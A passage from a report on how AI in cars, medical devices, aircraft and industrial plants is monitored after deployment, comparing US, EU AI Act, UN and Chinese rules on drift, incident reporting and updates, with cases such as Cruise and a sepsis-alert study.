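| Detect drift and incidents | The manufacturer, using the operator's reports | Confirmed outcomes, complaints, near misses, changes of equipment |
| Restrict use or return to an earlier version | The operator in an emergency, otherwise the manufacturer or a regulator | Possible harm, number of people exposed, safety of the alternative |
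| Repair | The manufacturer and its suppliers | Raw data from the incident and the exact software version |
| Retest | The manufacturer, and an outside assessor for major changes | The failed cases, new cases of the same type, and the old tests |
| Check the repair in service | The manufacturer, ideally with someone independent | Incidents and amount of use, before and after the repair |

Changes outside the software can cause drift. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. A hospital that logs such purchases can test the software before scanning the first patient with the new machine.

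The paper also describes feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Suppose software warns that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, and doctors give antibiotics in time. The patient stays well, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on such records would learn to give fewer warnings for patients like those it had helped. To avoid this, the hospital has to record the treatment as well as the outcome.

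Returning to an earlier version helps when an update caused the fault, but not when conditions have changed since training, because the earlier version was trained on even older data. The earlier version may also lack recent security patches. Operators therefore need a second option, such as restricting the system to fewer situations or working without it.

The 3/p rule shows how long it takes to check a repair. Before Waymo's first fix, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about 1.5 times a week. At that rate, the chance of two weeks without a violation is only about 5 percent, so two such weeks would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen. To show that it had fallen by 90 percent, to 0.15 a week, Waymo would need 3/0.15 = 20 weeks without a violation. Both figures assume that the cars meet as many school buses as before.

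### Road vehicles

Two voluntary standards apply most directly to AI in cars. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case and safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. If a company claims that its cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room, an indicator could be the number of times they pass closer. The company can then discover that the claim is false before a car hits anyone. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components throughout a vehicle's life, including after its release.

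The United Nations' vehicle regulations are binding in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for cyberattacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to know which software each vehicle runs and to check before an update whether it affects anything the authority approved. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes by itself within its lane. The car must record when the function starts and stops and when it asks the driver to take over.

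In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but since June 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes if automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control to the driver one second earlier. In June 2025, the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The order applies only to crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anybody.

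### Medical devices

Medical software needs a different kind of rule because developers may want to retrain it often. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since Congress amended the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve changes in advance. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers for a plan with three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

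Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain its tumour detection software for new scanners and promises to release a version only if it finds at least 95 percent of the tumours in a test set. The manufacturer could keep retraining until a version passes by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data.

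US manufacturers also have to tell the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days in some urgent cases, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. These duties apply to AI software as to any other device, but they begin only when somebody suspects the device, so a radiologist who never learns of a missed tumour won't report it.

### Aircraft and industrial plants

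The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. It published the second version of its guidance in March 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. But European aviation already has a reporting system that would pick up many AI failures. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers have to report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the system captures near misses, which the US crash order omits. The law also protects people who report their own honest mistakes.

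The most relevant document for factories, power grids and water plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding guidance published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise plant owners to ask first whether they need AI for the task, to keep people in charge of important decisions, and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

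### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. It shares some vocabulary with the Chinese framework. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems". Four articles of the Act deal with these risks in systems classified as high-risk.

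Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to identify and estimate foreseeable risks and adopt measures against them. The provider must also evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Risk management therefore continues in a cycle after the sale.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It sets no numbers, but providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Measures against attacks must cover poisoned data, tampered components and adversarial examples where appropriate. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. It also requires measures against feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn in service. A model that its developers retrain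 once a year on its own results could have the same problem.

Under Article 72, the provider must have a monitoring plan and collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 72* adds that the Commission will publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets three deadlines, counted from when the provider learns of the incident:

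- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

These are maximum periods. Providers have to report sooner if they establish that their system probably caused the incident, and they may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, they have to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They have to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Replacing a faulty model without keeping a copy could destroy the evidence, so a manufacturer should save the old version and its records before installing the new one.

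### Which products the Act reaches, and when

These four articles do not apply directly to many of the products in which an AI failure could kill someone. The Act applies directly to AI in medical devices that need outside certification, and to safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Most of the Act does not apply to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU laws. In aviation, the Commission only has to take the Act's technical requirements "into account" when it writes certain detailed rules.

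The 2026 amendment moved machinery, including industrial robots, into the same group as cars and aircraft. However, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those on monitoring and incident reports, to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. The aviation provisions refer only to the technical requirements, which include Articles 9 and 15 but not Articles 72 and 73.

For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of violations of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device law already covers deaths and injuries, with the same deadlines of 15 and 10 days. If AI advice led to a fatal overdose, the manufacturer would report it under that older law.

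The amendment also postponed most duties. According to the law firm Cooley, rules for stand-alone systems such as those in critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The start date of the monitoring duties is less clear. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains the classification of high-risk systems, the duties of providers and operators, and Articles 9 and 15, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats these two articles as having applied to regulated products such as medical devices since 2 August 2026.

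Under the official text, this date has little practical effect. The text exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A scanner that went on sale in autumn 2026 would therefore be exempt from Articles 72 and 73 too. The rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet either. A court could interpret the text differently, but on the most natural reading, the monitoring duties will cover hardly any systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

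The exemption can last for many years. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of an infusion pump before the deadline, it can keep selling pumps of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A pump built in 2035 could still be exempt, although the medical device law would apply to it. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

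### The Chinese framework's advice

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework recommends that developers test their systems regularly and be able to return commercial products to an earlier version. It also recommends that service providers monitor risks in real time and promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. This reporting recommendation is broader than Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires a report only after a serious incident, but the framework gives no deadlines.

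Service providers should check that their system keeps performing its minimum functions during faults or attacks. For instance, an AI system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic could return to fixed timings when its cameras fail. Drivers would wait longer, but conflicting roads would not get a green light at the same time.

The most detailed advice is for users in sectors where failures could endanger the public, such as hospitals and critical infrastructure. They should audit their systems regularly and avoid relying on AI alone for decisions. They should also record and analyse every case in which a person rejects the AI's decision.

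Records of how often doctors reject a system's recommendations can reveal a problem before anybody gets hurt. Suppose doctors reject 40 of 1,000 recommendations in March and 90 of 1,000 in April, after an update. The difference is more than four times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the hospital should investigate. The update may have made the advice worse, or a new group of doctors may be more sceptical. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since doctors who trust the software too much would also reject few recommendations. The hospital would therefore have to review some of the accepted recommendations too.

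The last piece of advice is that these users should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. They need practice as well as an off switch, because nurses who have not calculated a dose by hand for three years may be slow and make mistakes when the software fails. The framework recommends emergency plans and drills at the national level, and a hospital could run its own drill by working without the software for a morning.

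All of this is advice, but it may influence later rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that leading technical organisations and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to version 2.0, and suggests that the document could become a basis for future policy. TC260 has also invited experts to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC.

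### Which rules are binding?

| Rule | Main duty after deployment | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Check that the safety case still holds | Voluntary | 2020 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage AI safety throughout the vehicle's life | Voluntary | December 2024 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Monitor cyberattacks and report every year | Binding in countries that apply it | In force January 2021; all new EU vehicles since July 2024 |
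| UN Regulation 156 | Control and document software updates | Binding in countries that apply it | In force January 2021; all new EU vehicles since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Record the use of automated lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it | In force January 2021 |
| US crash reporting order | Report certain crashes | Binding on the named companies | June 2021, amended June 2025 |
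| FDA rules on planned changes | Keep changes within the approved plan | Guidance is advice; an approved plan sets binding limits | Law December 2022, guidance December 2024 |
| US medical device reporting | Report deaths and serious injuries | Binding | In force |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Keep monitoring performance and safety | Advice; detailed specifications proposed | March 2024, November 2025 |
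| EU aviation occurrence reporting | Report incidents and near misses | Binding | November 2015 |
| AI in operational technology | Keep human control and emergency plans | Advice | December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Manage risks; keep the system accurate, robust and secure | Binding | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Binding | Start disputed; little practical effect before December 2027 |
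| Chinese framework, version 1.0 | Monitor, report, record rejected decisions | Advice | September 2024 |

Most of the binding rules concern incidents, attacks or updates. Few currently require anyone to measure how often an AI component is wrong in ordinary use, though this error rate would reveal a slow decline in performance.

### Do reporting and monitoring work?

In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined the incident reports in the FDA's public database on about 950 medical devices with AI functions and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging whether these devices are safe and effective. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices may have caused few problems, but many failures also likely went unreported. The forms are designed for malfunctions such as a broken part, so they are poorly suited to software that runs normally but has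 become less accurate because the patient population has changed.

Hospitals can find failures in a system already in service by checking its predictions against confirmed diagnoses. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program had not gone through FDA review. It missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. It scored 0.63 on a measure of how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, where guessing gives 0.5. Its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the program, but ordinary use had not made this weakness obvious.

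A company can also deliberately leave facts out of a report. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. The agency later fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Regulators discovered the omission because there was video. Cruise had sent its first report on time, so a deadline alone would not have helped.

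Field studies of how companies maintain their models are rare. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables in the seabed for offshore wind farms. If the force on the arm that guides the cable gets too high, the arm retracts to protect the cable, which may then be buried too shallowly. They built a small model to warn the crew of peaks in this force up to three minutes ahead.

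The vehicle had about 650 streams of sensor data, but the accompanying records were unreliable. Some gave a depth and others an elevation, without a consistent reference point. The crew's daily report listed nearly three hours of work on one cable, but the sensors showed that trenching began many minutes after the reported start. So the researchers used the vehicle's position along the cable to work out when it was actually trenching. Failures per hour calculated from the daily reports would have been based on the wrong number of hours.

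To mimic real use, the researchers also trained the model on the cables buried so far, tested it on the next one, and repeated this for each new cable. This avoids the common mistake of mixing old and new data, which hides the effect of drift. Adding the engineers' knowledge to the model halved its false alarms. The model's discrimination score was 0.84.

Delays can also make monitoring useless. The engineers' dashboard in the office could lag up to 15 minutes behind the vehicle, so a warning sent through it could arrive long after the peak. The model therefore has to run on the vehicle, and it is small enough for that.

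Scaramuzza and Tamburri estimate from replayed data that the model's advice would reduce unproductive time by 11 percent. In live use, a crew that slowed down after a warning would change all the later readings, and crews might ignore some warnings. The study is good evidence about the state of industrial records, but it doesn't show that maintaining a model in service prevents accidents. The medical studies don't show this either, because none of them compares injuries with and without monitoring.

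### Too much paperwork or too little enforcement?

Companies complain that the rules cost too much for what they achieve. The European Union accepted part of this complaint when it postponed the high-risk duties. It said it did so because the technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess products were all late. Cooley explains that without the standards, companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. The guidance on incident reports was also late, since the Act required it by 2 August 2025 and the European Commission was collecting comments on a draft until 7 November.

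Good monitoring is also expensive. Suppose one scan in 200 shows a tumour, and the software misses one tumour in 20 and flags 10 percent of all scans. A second radiologist would have to read about 3,600 unflagged scans to find one missed tumour. A small hospital could not afford enough readings to estimate the miss rate. But if 100 hospitals each check 360 unflagged scans, the manufacturer can expect to find about ten missed tumours, which is enough for a rough estimate.

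The law already reduces some of the duplication. Medical device manufacturers can add the AI Act's monitoring requirements to the system they already run under the medical device law, provided the protection is equivalent. The 2026 amendment also lets the Commission drop specific requirements where another EU law offers at least the same protection.

The opposite complaint is that the rules are too weak. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a provider and a regulator can disagree about whether 95 percent is enough. Reports depend on what companies know and choose to disclose. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, in *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, explains that some duties belong to a system's operator and others stay with its original developer. The oper, under the Act, must keep automatic records for at least six months, but the operators'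 duties have also been postponed. If a hospital keeps no records, the manufacturer has little to analyse. Six months may also be too short for cancer software, because a patient may discover a missed tumour a year later.

Supporters of the Act can point to its penalties, which for systems supervised by the EU's AI Office include daily payments of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities are responsible for most medical and industrial products. The Cruise case suggests that permission to operate can matter more than fines. Two million dollars was a small sum for a company owned by General Motors, but California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service.

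Both complaints can be true, because a company can fill in many forms without recording how often its system is wrong. Regulators could ask for shorter, more useful reports that give the software version, the amount of use, the confirmed errors and how the company looked for them. They could also compare these reports with data the company does not control, such as cancer registries or footage from Austin's school bus cameras.

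Cost is a weaker reason to exempt existing designs from the new duties. A manufacturer keeps the exemption until it significantly redesigns the product, and loses it even if the redesign is meant to make the product safer. Lawmakers could have exempted old products from the design requirements but still required manufacturers to monitor them and report incidents. That would have cost less than redesigning the products and produced data on systems already in use.
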